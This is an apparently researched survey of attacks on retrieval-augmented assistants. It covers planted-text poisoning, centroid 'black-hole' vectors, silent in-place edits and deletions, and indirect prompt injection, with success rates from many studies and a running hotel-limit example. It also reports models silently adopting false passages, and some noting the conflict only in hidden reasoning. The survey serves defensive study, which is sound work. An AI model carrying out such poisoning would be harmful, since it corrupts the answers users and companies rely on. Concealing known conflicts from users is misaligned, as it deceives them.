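*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested a related idea on newer models. Its planted text is at most 100 words long, names the correct answer and explicitly rejects it. The researchers tested eight models, from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5, and kept only questions that the untampered system answered correctly, so every success replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Success rates ranged from 31% to 94%. Removing the explicit rejection lowered the rate by an average of 17 percentage points on the four models they retested.

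Their averages suggest that stronger models resist better, but the improvement depends heavily on the attack. DenialRAG succeeded for 83.5% of questions on the four cheaper models and 53.2% on the four they class as frontier models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash). On GPT-5.5, DenialRAG succeeded for 31% to 44% of questions, while CorruptRAG succeeded for 69% to 91%. GPT-4o, an older model, resisted CorruptRAG better than GPT-5.5 did. A company that tests its model against one attack and gets a low success rate has therefore learned little about how well the model resists other attacks.

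The success rates of the same attacks also differ between research groups. The table shows the range each group found across datasets and models when it planted one text per question. The CorruptRAG ranges are for the version in which a language model rewords the planted text.

| Tested by | Models that answered | PoisonedRAG, one text | CorruptRAG, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | 52–83% | 85–97% |
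| Zhurekbay and colleagues | Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 | 25–73% | 36–91% |
| *SilentRetrieval* | Llama-2-7B | 45–48% | not tested |
| *ToxicRAG* | Four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | 22–46% | 55–77% |

Differences between models can't explain all of this. Both Zhang and colleagues and Zhurekbay and colleagues tested the reworded CorruptRAG on GPT-4o with the same three collections and k = 5, but the former measured success rates of 85% to 89% and the latter 36% to 57%. One difference is that Zhurekbay and colleagues discarded questions the clean system got wrong, which may have left them with harder targets, but that probably doesn't account for a gap of 30 to 50 points.

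The measured success rate also depends on how successes are counted. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the false answer appeared in the response, even if the response mentioned it only to reject it. Their manual check found only small differences, for instance 92% instead of 97% for GPT-4. The difference was larger in *SilentRetrieval*, where PoisonedRAG with one text scored 64.3% on Natural Questions by text matching, but 48.2% when GPT-4 judged whether the response endorsed the false answer.

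The *ToxicRAG* results are better evidence about the generation condition than about retrieval, because the paper's index for Natural Questions held only 115 to 127 genuine passages plus 100 planted ones. At least one planted text reached the top five for every question, though not always the one meant for that question. Reaching the prompt was evidently not enough, since the PoisonedRAG attack put a planted text in first place for 90% of these questions but succeeded for at most 46%. The paper's own attack often succeeded without first place, which it took for only 47% of questions while succeeding for 86% to 91%.

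### Vectors that match many unrelated questions

All the attacks above target questions that the attacker chose beforehand. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the Black-Hole Attack, in which the retriever selects planted embeddings for many questions the attacker has never seen.

A vector planted near the average of all the embeddings is closer to most documents than any other document is, and often closer to users' questions as well. This happens when the embeddings have many dimensions. If they scatter around their average with total variance m, the squared distance between two typical embeddings is about 2m, but the squared distance from either of them to the average is only about m. With hundreds of dimensions, these distances vary little from pair to pair. Genuine documents almost never lie near the average, so hardly any are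 as close to as many embeddings as the planted vector is. In simulations with ten dimensions the effect was nearly absent, because points usually have a neighbour closer than the average.

Real collections cover many subjects, so a single vector planted at the collection's average is retrieved less often. Li and colleagues had much more success planting vectors near the centres of many separate groups of documents. When the planted vectors equalled 1% of the index, at least one of them reached the top ten for up to 94.4% of the questions on HotpotQA. On MS-MARCO, the share was between 46% and 72% with exact search, depending on the encoder.

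These percentages measure retrieval, not how often users received a particular false answer, so they aren't comparable with the success rates above. To measure the effect on answers, Li and colleagues poisoned the index of LongRAG, a RAG system, and scored its answers by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The score fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, another set of questions that need several facts.

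The attack also worked on a knowledge base of 138 million documents, where planted vectors reached the top ten for 75.6% of questions in one version and 89.8% in another, so a large index again gave little protection. But in the main experiments, the number of planted vectors grows with the index. One per cent of HotpotQA's 5.2 million texts is about 52,000 vectors, whereas the targeted attacks used one or five texts per question.

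Planting a vector also requires unusual access. An employee who uploads a page cannot choose its embedding, because the ingestion program computes it from the text. The attacker must either write to the index directly or alter the ready-made embeddings in a public dataset that the company imports. Li and colleagues tested three such datasets, and planted vectors reached the top ten results for more than 93% of questions in each.

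One version of the attack uses only public collections of questions to decide where to place its vectors. It had limited effect on 4 of the 14 datasets, and in all 4 the questions and documents had very similar embeddings. Genuine passages close to the question can outrank a planted vector that is moderately close to everything. A policy page answers the Lisbon question almost directly, so that question is probably safer than a vague one that no document covers well.

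### What the laboratory rates leave out

Xu and colleagues classify PoisonedRAG as an attack that assumes the attacker knows a fixed set of questions in advance. But users word their questions differently. When Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on targeted questions rephrased by GPT-4, its success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. So the attacker needs to guess the subject of the question much more than its exact words.

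The experiments mostly use closed questions, because an experimenter can check a name or a number automatically. Many questions to a company assistant are also closed, including the one about the hotel limit. A request to compare two suppliers or summarise a dispute has no single false answer to count, so the rates above don't measure how far one planted text would shift the response.

In most of these tests, the planted passages are also short enough to go into the index whole. *Confundo* (2026) argues that earlier attacks work only when the text is short enough not to be split into chunks. In a longer document, a chunk boundary can separate the part that resembles the question from the part that makes the false claim. Splitting doesn't always help the defender, though. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* notes that it may dilute, concentrate or repeat planted content across the index,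 depending on the size and overlap of the chunks.

A success rate doesn't show that the planted text caused each false answer, an objection that *Prevented is Not Protected* makes to aggregate rates in general. In the 2024 experiment, the untampered assistant answered only 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly, so some of the attack's successes replaced one wrong answer with another. With a sample of 100 questions, a measured rate of 50% also has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is larger than the narrow leads that some papers report for their own attacks.

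CorruptRAG and DenialRAG also require the attacker to know the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic because the attacker can ask the assistant beforehand, but that fits poorly with their assumption that the attacker cannot query its language model directly. Anyone can look up the answers to the trivia questions in these benchmarks. An outsider without access to the assistant may have no way to learn a company's internal figures, but any employee who has read the travel policy already knows the 140-euro limit.

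## What language models do with false text in their context

When an altered chunk reaches the prompt, the model can draw its answer from the chunk or from its own parametric knowledge. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a knowledge conflict. A page that gives Porto as the capital of Portugal creates a conflict, but a false hotel limit does not, because the model has no figure of its own.

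A language model writes its answer roughly a word at a time, computing the probabilities for each word from both the whole prompt and the weights fixed in training. Both sources affect the same probabilities, and no separate part of the model compares them and decides between them. Some researchers have looked for their separate effects in attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the one the model is about to write. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a 2023 study found some heads that promote the answer in the context and others that promote the memorised one. Later work found that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

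In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) compared models' answers to questions with and without a document in the prompt. They counted the context as overriding correct knowledge when a model answered correctly without the document but repeated the document's wrong answer with it. For every ten percentage points of extra probability a model assigned to its original answer, it followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject.

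### From stubborn models to receptive ones

Early experiments found the opposite problem from the one that worries owners of RAG assistants today. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model answered correctly, replaced the answer in the supporting passage with another name, and asked again. One altered passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917. They measured the memorisation ratio,

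M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is the share of questions for which the model still gave the original answer and p_s the share for which it gave the substituted one. Their models rarely adopted the substitute more than half the time, and the ratio rose with size, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues considered this a fault, since a model that ignores its documents can't keep up with changing facts. They showed that training on altered passages nearly removed it. A company whose travel policy changes every year wants a model trained like that, and so does anyone who plans to falsify the policy.

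Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the substitutions had been too crude. A passage in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument gives itself away. They had ChatGPT write a whole coherent passage for each false answer instead. With two such passages and no others, GPT-4 kept its original answer only 8.9% of the time. With one passage for each side it did so 65.4% of the time, and even when false passages outnumbered supporting ones by two to one, it held on in half the cases. (GPT-4 got only about half of these questions right unaided, so some of what it held on to was wrong.)

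This matters for in-place edits, which resemble the crude substitutions. If the travel policy also contains a worked example in which three nights cost 420 euros, changing 140 to 410 makes the page inconsistent, and a model may detect the contradiction. Without such an example, the edited page is as coherent as the original.

ClashEval altered values by set amounts in documents for 1,294 questions and tested models including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both leading models in 2024. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o repeated the document's error 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. The models accepted larger errors less often. For a drug with a maximum daily dose of 30 mg, GPT-4o accepted an altered figure of 45 mg but not 3 mg or 300 mg. A human reader would also be most likely to catch the larger errors, so the model helps least with the small ones that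 people are more likely to miss.

More recently, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, tested whether a correct passage in the same prompt protects the answer. They used six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and for each model only questions that it answered correctly with no passage at all. A false passage alone led the models to the false answer for 75.4% of these questions. Adding the correct passage cut this to 21.0%, but the order mattered a great deal: the rate was 3.9% with the correct passage first and 38.1% with the false one first. Many assistants paste in passages by rank, so a false passage that ranks first may have an extra advantage. (In these prompts the first passage also stood closest to the question, and the researchers can't say which of the two made the difference.)

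A planted page usually has to compete with the genuine one, as in the 21% case. Editing the genuine page removes the correct figure, which puts the model in the same position as in the 75% case unless another page repeats that figure.

An accurate page can also mislead a model if it applies to a different year or place. When Wang and colleagues gave models true statements like this, such as a state's minimum wage for the following year, 29.3% of answers switched to the wrong value. Adding the correct passage reduced that to 0.9%. Last year's hotel limits are therefore a danger mainly when the retriever misses this year's.

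### The instruction to answer only from the context

Developers often tell the model to use only the passages supplied, because a model that fills gaps from memory may give outdated or invented details. But this also means the model must set aside the answer it would give from memory. If the passage is false, a model that follows the instruction can repeat it or decline to answer, but can't correct it.

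*Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) reports results for an older model, GPT-4o-mini, when it was given documents containing factual errors. It answered 71% of questions correctly in the benchmark's ordinary set-up and none in a configuration that used only external knowledge. GPT-3.5, which had little knowledge of its own to rely on, fell only from 9% to 3%.

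Less absolute wording can have a similar effect. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) compared a prompt that lets the model use both sources with one that asks it to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or abstain. On events from before the models' training cutoff, the second prompt raised the rate at which GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer from 42.7% to 74.8%, and o4-mini's from 33.9% to 87.0%. When the passage was true, it lowered GPT-5.1's rate of correct answers from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model abstained. Lai and Huang traced the harm to the priority given to the passage. On a set of recent events, giving the passage priority without any check raised the false-answer rate, and adding the check lowered it again, though a fluent false passage has few visible faults for a check to find.

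Wang and colleagues tried a strict instruction that also required the model to abstain when passages conflict. With the false and correct passages together, abstentions rose from 1.7% to 44.5%, so the models missed or ignored more than half of the conflicts. With only the false passage in the prompt, they chose the false answer 69.4% of the time. They were following the instruction, since the passage applied to the question and nothing contradicted it.

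### The September 2026 context-tampering study

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measures what happens under such an instruction as more of the retrieved text becomes false. The attacker rewrites passages after the retriever has selected them, for example through a compromised cache or by editing stored documents in place, but cannot change which ones it selects. This setup isolates the model's part in the failure and also matches an in-place edit that barely changes a document's embedding.

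The system was small enough for a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, received the top three passages from an index of about 19,600 sentences from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and ten passages that Fasolino wrote. The prompt instructed the model to answer only from the context or reply that it lacked enough information. Three mechanical rules altered the text by swapping a name for another of the same type, changing a number or inserting a negation. Combining the three rules with three requested levels of alteration, 49 question slots and three random draws gave 1,323 runs. Four control conditions of 147 runs each brought the total to 1,911.

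A rule can alter a passage only if the passage contains something the rule applies to. When Fasolino requested changes to all three passages, the number rule altered all three in 6% of runs. The results below therefore count only the passages that a rule actually altered.

| Passages altered | Correct answers lost (95% interval) | Answers that declined to commit | Answers with a planted value | Runs |
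|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% (0.0–1.3%) | 31.3% | 0.0% | 418 |
| 1 | 35.7% (25.0–47.6%) | 34.8% | 10.8% | 511 |
| 2 | 54.0% (40.1–66.5%) | 46.0% | 23.5% | 289 |
| 3 | 72.0% (51.5–92.0%) | 62.9% | 15.2% | 105 |

"Correct answers lost" is a share of the runs in which the model answered correctly from the unaltered passages. The next two columns are shares of all runs. The top row serves as a control because the rule had nothing to change, so the model read clean text.

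However, the rows contain different mixes of questions, because some passages contain more that can be altered than others. The model declined to commit in 31.3% of the runs with no altered passage but in only 12.2% of the study's separate clean-context runs, although it read clean text in both. So the differences between rows probably aren't due only to the added false passages. But the jump from almost nothing to about a third is too large to be explained by the mix of questions, since the model hardly ever lost a correct answer in the top row, where its text stayed the same.

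The controls show that the instruction stopped the model from falling back on its own knowledge. The model was right 83.7% of the time when it had no passages and was allowed to answer from its own knowledge, and 77.6% of the time with clean retrieved passages. With three true but irrelevant passages, it refused to answer in all 147 runs. When asked which team the American footballer Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered correctly without passages, but with the retrieved ones it replied that it had too little information. Fasolino concludes that under this instruction context replaces parametric knowledge rather than competing with it. The six-point gap in accuracy is less certain than the refusals, because the run without passages needed a different instruction.

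### Four different outcomes

The 72% figure counts lost correct answers, whatever the model gave in their place, so it is not the share of users who would receive a false statement. In the hotel example, the model might repeat the false value and give the limit as 410 euros. It might give neither value, for instance by answering vaguely that the limit depends on the city. It might also refuse to answer, with or without quoting the false value. A refusal that quotes it might report that a passage mentions 410 euros but that the information is insufficient.

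Of the answers that contained a planted value, 57.6% also declined to commit to an answer. An administrator who counts every refusal as a failed attack would therefore overcount failures, because the employee has still read the number 410. Refusals are also an unreliable sign of an attack, because irrelevant passages cause them too.

The model refused more often and repeated planted values less often when all three passages were altered than when two were. Planted names and planted numbers each appeared in 15.2% of answers overall, compared with 1.1% for inserted negations, although the scoring probably misses some negations. In the few runs where the number rule altered all three passages, about nine by the study's percentages, every answer contained a planted number. These runs are too few to rely on, but they are the closest case to a falsified spending limit.

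### What the study can't settle, and what its author withdrew

Fasolino tested one small compressed model with one retriever. The 49 question slots contain only 37 distinct questions, mostly about well-known people and places. The scoring was automatic, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The mechanical edits sometimes left contradictions that a careful attacker would remove. We can therefore infer little about other assistants from the absolute rates. The study also covers only the passages retrieved for a question, whereas *RAGStress* (2026) is a benchmark for systems whose knowledge base has degraded.

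This version replaces an earlier one that contained a serious error. The earlier program calculated the number of passages to alter from a requested proportion p as m = max(1, ⌊kp⌋), which is never zero, so the supposedly clean baseline contained one altered passage. Fasolino found the mistake after a reviewer doubted the resulting numbers. Fasolino withdrew the baseline and the reported fall in accuracy from 77.9% to 43.5%, which had combined the effect of the attack with a difference between test conditions. Fasolino also withdrew the ranking of the three kinds of edit, because their results overlap and the rules had altered different amounts of text, and the claim that unsupported answers became rarer under attack, because the measure had counted every refusal as supported. Fasolino no longer advises retrieving more passages and now considers refusal a weaker warning sign than before.

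### Why a citation or a confident tone doesn't reveal the error

A citation shows the employee which document the assistant points to and, at best, that the document supports the answer. If somebody has changed the figure in the travel policy to 410 euros, an answer of 410 euros that links to the policy is correctly cited. The link may even do harm by making the false figure more credible. Citations are still useful for catching models that misquote accurate documents, and they give an investigator a place to start.

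*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from its memory. The experimenters take a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one and ask again. If the answer changes, it came from the passages. One model answered from an edited passage that dated the iPhone to 1967, so its answer was faithful to the context but false. If the answer stays the same, the model was relying on memory, and a citation to the passage would credit a source that didn't supply the answer.

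The tone of an answer is also a poor guide to whether it is true. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) graded answers by hand from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). When GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered wrongly after reading three false passages, their answers scored about 1.6 points higher than their wrong answers after reading ordinary Wikipedia passages. The study covers only 100 questions and older models, and one person's judgement of tone is imprecise, but a gap of 1.6 on a two-point scale is hard to dismiss. The likely reason is that a false passage states an answer plainly, whereas a genuine passage that leads to a wrong answer often doesn't contain the right one. Tone would then reflect how clear the text is, with little relation to whether the text is true.

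A model could still warn the user that a passage contradicts what it learned in training. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested this with five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that all five answered correctly unaided. Every prompt contained a document that contradicted the right answer, but only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. The most common failure was silent adoption, in which the model followed the document without comment. In flagged adoption, which was most visible in the Gemini and Qwen models, the model pointed out the conflict but followed the document anyway. Gemini and the two open-weight models also noted the conflict more often in their reasoning, which many chat interfaces hide by default, than in their answers to the user.

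These warnings depend on a conflict. A model with no prior knowledge of the hotel limit has nothing to flag, however candid it is.

### Text that gives instructions

An attacker can also put instructions to the model into a document, and the assistant retrieves them as if they were evidence. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it can work because the developer's instructions and the documents reach the model as one stretch of text. Fasolino cites 2023 work by Greshake and others showing that any channel that delivers text to a deployed model can carry such instructions.

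In the ConfusedPilot tests on Microsoft 365 Copilot, described earlier, the false statement in the planted document supplied an answer, and the instruction to prefer that document worked against the competing evidence.

An instruction is easier to look for than a false fact. A reviewer or a filter can search a travel policy for sentences addressed to an AI system, because they are out of place there. A filter for commands would let through a false figure of 410 euros, which looks just like the correct figure of 140.

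### Stronger models and private facts

Some stronger models are better at resisting false text about facts they already know. Luo and colleagues found that GPT and Claude kept their own correct answers most often, and *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites a finding that systems built on Claude resist markedly better than other families in identical RAG set-ups. But stronger models don't always resist better. In ClashEval, GPT-4o followed false documents more often than the smaller Claude Sonnet. In Wang and colleagues' tests, false passages misled Qwen3 models on 63.7% of questions at 8 billion parameters, 70.9% at 14 billion and 85.4% at 32 billion, though each model faced only questions it knew the answers to, so the larger ones may have faced more obscure facts. *MedMeta* (2026), a test of medical summaries, reports that every model, whatever its size or specialisation, worked misinformation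 into coherent but false conclusions.

Lai and Huang's comparison comes closest to separating known facts from private ones. They asked models about events before and after their training cutoffs. Without a passage, the models could answer only 1.3% to 10% of the questions about later events, so those events are a reasonable stand-in for facts inside a company. The figures below come from the prompt that allowed both sources.

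| Model | False answer adopted, earlier events | False answer adopted, later events | Correct answer from a true passage, later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 71.6% | 71.6% |

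GPT-5.1 was far more resistant to false passages than GPT-4.1 mini on earlier events, but the two were almost equal on later ones. The values in the last two columns are close for every model, so the models used false passages about as readily as true ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted the fewest false answers, but it was also less likely to use true passages, and its two rates are identical. This general caution prevents bad answers but loses a company just as many good ones.

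None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the figures for well-known facts may already be too pessimistic. There is less reason to expect progress on private facts. A more capable model may notice that a page contradicts itself, or that a limit of 41,000 euros is absurd, but it can't learn from more public text whether this company pays 140 euros or 410. *Architecture Matters* similarly notes that some correct benchmark answers under attack may come from recall rather than from weighing the evidence. An assistant that does well on trivia questions may therefore do much worse on questions about the travel policy.

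A company would not want a model that disregards every surprising document. If the company's hotel limit really does differ from most firms' limits, the model has to use the figure in the company's policy.

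## How silent edits to many existing documents spread into answers

The damage from edits to a company's existing pages depends mainly on which pages change and whether other pages still give the correct figure. The edits can come from a saboteur or from a clerk with a faulty spreadsheet.

### One figure, from the file to the answer

Suppose somebody changes 140 to 410 in the travel policy and saves the file. On its next run, the ingestion program detects the new modification date, extracts the text and splits it again. Both figures have three digits, so the chunk boundaries don't move and only one chunk differs. The program computes a new embedding for that chunk and overwrites the old entry. The title, file path and access rights stay the same, but the date is newer, so an assistant that weights recent documents more heavily may rank the policy slightly higher.

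An edit made directly to the stored chunk can last a long time. Many ingestion programs save time by skipping files that haven't changed, so the false chunk may stay in the index until somebody next edits the policy. A full re-ingestion would replace the false chunk, probably without anyone learning that it had been there.

The new embedding of an edited page is almost identical to the old one. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) compared 100 passages from US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) documents with copies that contained an altered number. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of original and copy averaged 0.9996 and never fell below 0.9974.

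Suppose the travel policy behaves like those passages. A cosine of 0.9996 corresponds to an angle of about 1.6 degrees, so a page that scored 0.83 against any question before such an edit would score at least 0.81 afterwards. For the hotel question, the policy would therefore stay ahead of the Lisbon page, which scored 0.79. At the lowest similarity that Patil measured, the policy's score could fall to about 0.788, which would put it in second place, but it would still be included in the prompt.

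Encoders in general are poor at numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of them on 1,000 questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two candidate answers that differed only in the number. On average, the right answer scored higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built on large language models did slightly better than older types (56% against 51%). But an encoder that handled numbers better wouldn't protect the hotel answer, because the employee's question contains no number and both figures match it equally well.

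The prompt therefore contains the policy in its usual place, now with the figure 410. The model has no other figure to compare it with and answers that the limit is 410 euros, with a link to the official policy.

### What an edit gains over an added page

The attacks in PoisonedRAG and *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) succeed only if a planted document reaches the prompt in competition with true documents and then steers the answer. If someone instead changes a figure in an existing policy document, the edited version ranks where the original did, and it no longer contains the true figure.

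Removing that figure matters because models tend to prefer clean evidence to a retrieved passage that contradicts it, according to earlier work cited in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026). In tests by Wang and colleagues, a correct passage also greatly weakened the effect of a false one.

Most attack research does not let the attacker make such edits. *InceptionRAG* (2026), for example, assumes that the attacker cannot modify or delete existing documents, which is reasonable for a knowledge base that collects text from public websites. Exceptions include *The Silent Saboteur*, an attack listed by Xu and colleagues that edits relevant documents, and a test in *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) that replaces the whole content of a retrieved document with false text. In the question-answering tests, the false text is repeated ten times, so the edit is hardly quiet. The success rates measured for added documents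 are therefore weak evidence about quiet edits, and they probably understate the risk for a figure with only one source.

Editing also has disadvantages for an attacker. The attacker needs permission to change an existing document, and a wiki or shared drive will usually record the change. Some readers may also remember what the document used to say, whereas a planted page may have no readers. Silent edits are probably most dangerous in documents that the assistant uses often but people no longer open.

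### Deletion

Deleting a document T is also an edit, which changes the knowledge base from D to D without T. If the travel policy is deleted, the Lisbon page ranks first and the expenses FAQ, with a score of 0.71, enters the prompt. The answer then depends on those pages, and if one of them repeats the limit, the employee may not notice the deletion.

Deleting the current policy can make last year's version harmful if it is still in the index, because outdated pages mislead models mainly when the current one is missing. Deletion also leaves an investigator very little to examine, because every passage in the prompt is genuine.

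No published study seems to measure deletion as an attack. *RAGStress*, the benchmark for degraded knowledge bases, is a rough substitute because it compares five models with and without retrieved documents. The models answered 98.6% to 100% of its exam questions correctly with clean documents and 42.3% to 86.7% without any. They had probably seen many of these questions in training, so an assistant that loses its only page on a private rule should do worse.

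### Summaries, caches and reports

Some assistants cache their answers and reuse them for similar questions without searching the index again. Employees also copy answers into other documents. One may put the 410-euro limit into a guide for new staff in Lisbon and save it on the shared drive, where the next ingestion run will pick it up. Another may ask the assistant to budget a three-night trip for twelve people. At 410 euros per person per night, the total is 14,760 euros, while the correct limit gives 5,040. Anyone who later searches for "410" to find and correct the copies will miss the budget if it contains only the total.

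Suppose the personnel department then restores the figure to 140. The policy is correct again after the next ingestion run, but the cache may keep returning 410 until its entries expire, and the index still contains the staff guide. The assistant may retrieve both pages for the next hotel question. The prompt would then contain the same conflict that a planted page would have caused, except that an honest employee wrote the guide and its version history looks normal. If the index contains three such documents, more of them give the false figure than the correct one.

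Biba's rule would give every derived text the lowest integrity level among its inputs. That works if software creates the text and records its inputs, but if an employee retypes a figure from another document, the record will not include that document.

This chain is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured how far a false figure travels along it. Xu and colleagues observe that poisoned content can persist across questions and sessions. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the company Conscia, warns of a similar problem in assistants' memory, the notes that some assistants keep between conversations. He explains that somebody can plant a false fact once and the assistant may act on it weeks later, in a conversation unrelated to the attacker.

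### How many prompts do random edits reach?

The next calculations are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose a share p of all chunks contains an edit, the edits fall at random, and the assistant retrieves five chunks (k = 5). Each retrieved chunk is then clean with probability 1 − p, so

Pr(at least one edited chunk) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵,

Pr(at least three edited chunks) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

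| Share of chunks edited | At least one of five edited | At least three of five edited |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |

In the example company, 1% is 150 of the 15,000 chunks. About one question in twenty would have an edited chunk in its prompt, but fewer answers than that would be wrong. When only one chunk contains the figure the employee wants, the chance that it was edited is p, or 1%. For a question that draws on all five chunks, such as a comparison of suppliers, the chance of a wrong answer is closer to 4.9%.

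Scattered errors are fairly easy to outvote because, even with a tenth of the chunks damaged, false chunks form a majority in fewer than one prompt in a hundred (last column).

### Edits on one topic

All of this assumes that the edits are random. Suppose that 12 chunks in the index deal with hotel limits and that every hotel question draws its five chunks from those 12. If somebody edits all 12, every hotel question gets five false chunks, although 99.92% of the index is intact. The same number of random edits would put an edited chunk into only about 0.4% of prompts. Editing six of the 12, or 0.04% of the index, would give each hotel question an even chance of getting mostly false chunks, if every set of five is equally likely.

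The useful measure is the share of edited chunks among those that compete for a particular question. As with added documents, the size of the rest of the index hardly matters. Monitoring the assistant's overall accuracy may do little to reveal the edits. If 2% of all questions concern hotels, edits to hotel documents can lower that accuracy by at most two percentage points, which an administrator could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

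A single accident can also introduce errors into many documents. A script that converts prices with last year's exchange rate will alter every price list it processes, and a badly adjusted scanner may drop the decimal points from a whole cabinet of invoices. These errors are consistent with one another, so comparing one price list with the next won't reveal them. An isolated typing mistake is much more likely to conflict with a correct page.

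### What a manual audit would miss

An administrator who suspects a problem might read 300 documents chosen at random. If a share p of the documents contains an edit, and the administrator recognises every edit they read, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That is 5% when one document in a hundred is affected and 74% when one in a thousand is. The formula assumes a very large collection; for a company with 2,000 documents, the chances are 4% and 72%. The administrator of a large collection would need to read about 3,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one edit when one document in a thousand is affected.

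Real audits would catch fewer edits, because 410 euros looks about as plausible as 140. If the reader recognises only half of the edits, the chance of missing all of them at p = 1% rises from 5% to 22%. Finding one edit should prompt a search, but it doesn't reveal the others.

Random sampling is especially poor at catching edits on one topic. If the 12 hotel chunks come from three documents, a random sample of 300 of the 2,000 documents has a 61% chance of missing all three. The same effort would probably be better spent on the chunks that the assistant retrieves most often, and on topics where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

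### Damage of different kinds: the RAGStress results

*RAGStress* is the broadest test of what models do with the edited chunks in their prompts, which the arithmetic doesn't cover. It used 182,546 documents and 52,500 evaluations. The researchers took 14,042 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and turned each into a short reference article that names the correct option. They then had a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, write 12 damaged versions of each article, covering four kinds of damage at three levels of severity.

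Factual corruption replaces the correct option with a wrong one. Contradiction keeps the correct option but adds a sentence that presents a different one as correct. A numeric typo changes a digit in the answer but not which option the article presents as correct. Relevance poisoning appends a few off-topic sentences. The researchers then asked five models 700 questions under 15 conditions, retrieving five chunks each time. A filter restricted which versions the retriever could return, so in each damage condition every retrieved chunk had the same kind of damage.

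The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three severity levels.

| Model | No documents | Clean | Factual corruption | Contradiction | Numeric typo | Off-topic text | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 92.2 | 98.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 91.3 |
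| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 92.5 | 99.0 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 88.6 | 94.0 | 74.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, gained most from clean documents, which raised its accuracy from 42.3% to 98.6%. With factually corrupted documents, its accuracy fell to 27%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. This condition is the closest to an in-place edit of a figure's only source, because the article on the question is false and no other version is available. All five models did worse with these articles than with none.

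The scores on clean documents are so high partly because each article repeats the exam question and states the answer outright. Few company documents do this. The models scored within 1.4 points of one another on clean documents, so an administrator who tested them only on those would have had no warning of the gap of more than 47 points between Opus 4.6 and Llama under factual corruption.

A model's size or reputation doesn't predict its resistance well. The small open-weight model did worst and an expensive proprietary one did best, but the models in between don't follow that order. Qwen3-32B scored 4.5 points higher than Opus 4.6 without documents, but 45 points lower under factual corruption. DeepSeek R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, did about as well as Sonnet 4 under the same corruption. Five models are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers accessed them through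 different services, which may explain some of the differences. Claude 3 Haiku wrote all the false text, which may also have affected the two Claude models' results.

Severity made little difference for factual corruption, where "obvious" errors misled models about as often as "subtle" ones, with gaps of no more than three points. In ClashEval, by contrast, models accepted larger errors less often. The exam format may explain the difference, since each article names one option as correct and a model can copy the letter. For contradictions, the middle level did the most harm to four of the five models. Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% at that level and about 56% at the other two. A language model assigned the severity labels and nobody checked them against human judgement, so this pattern may come from how it wrote the text.

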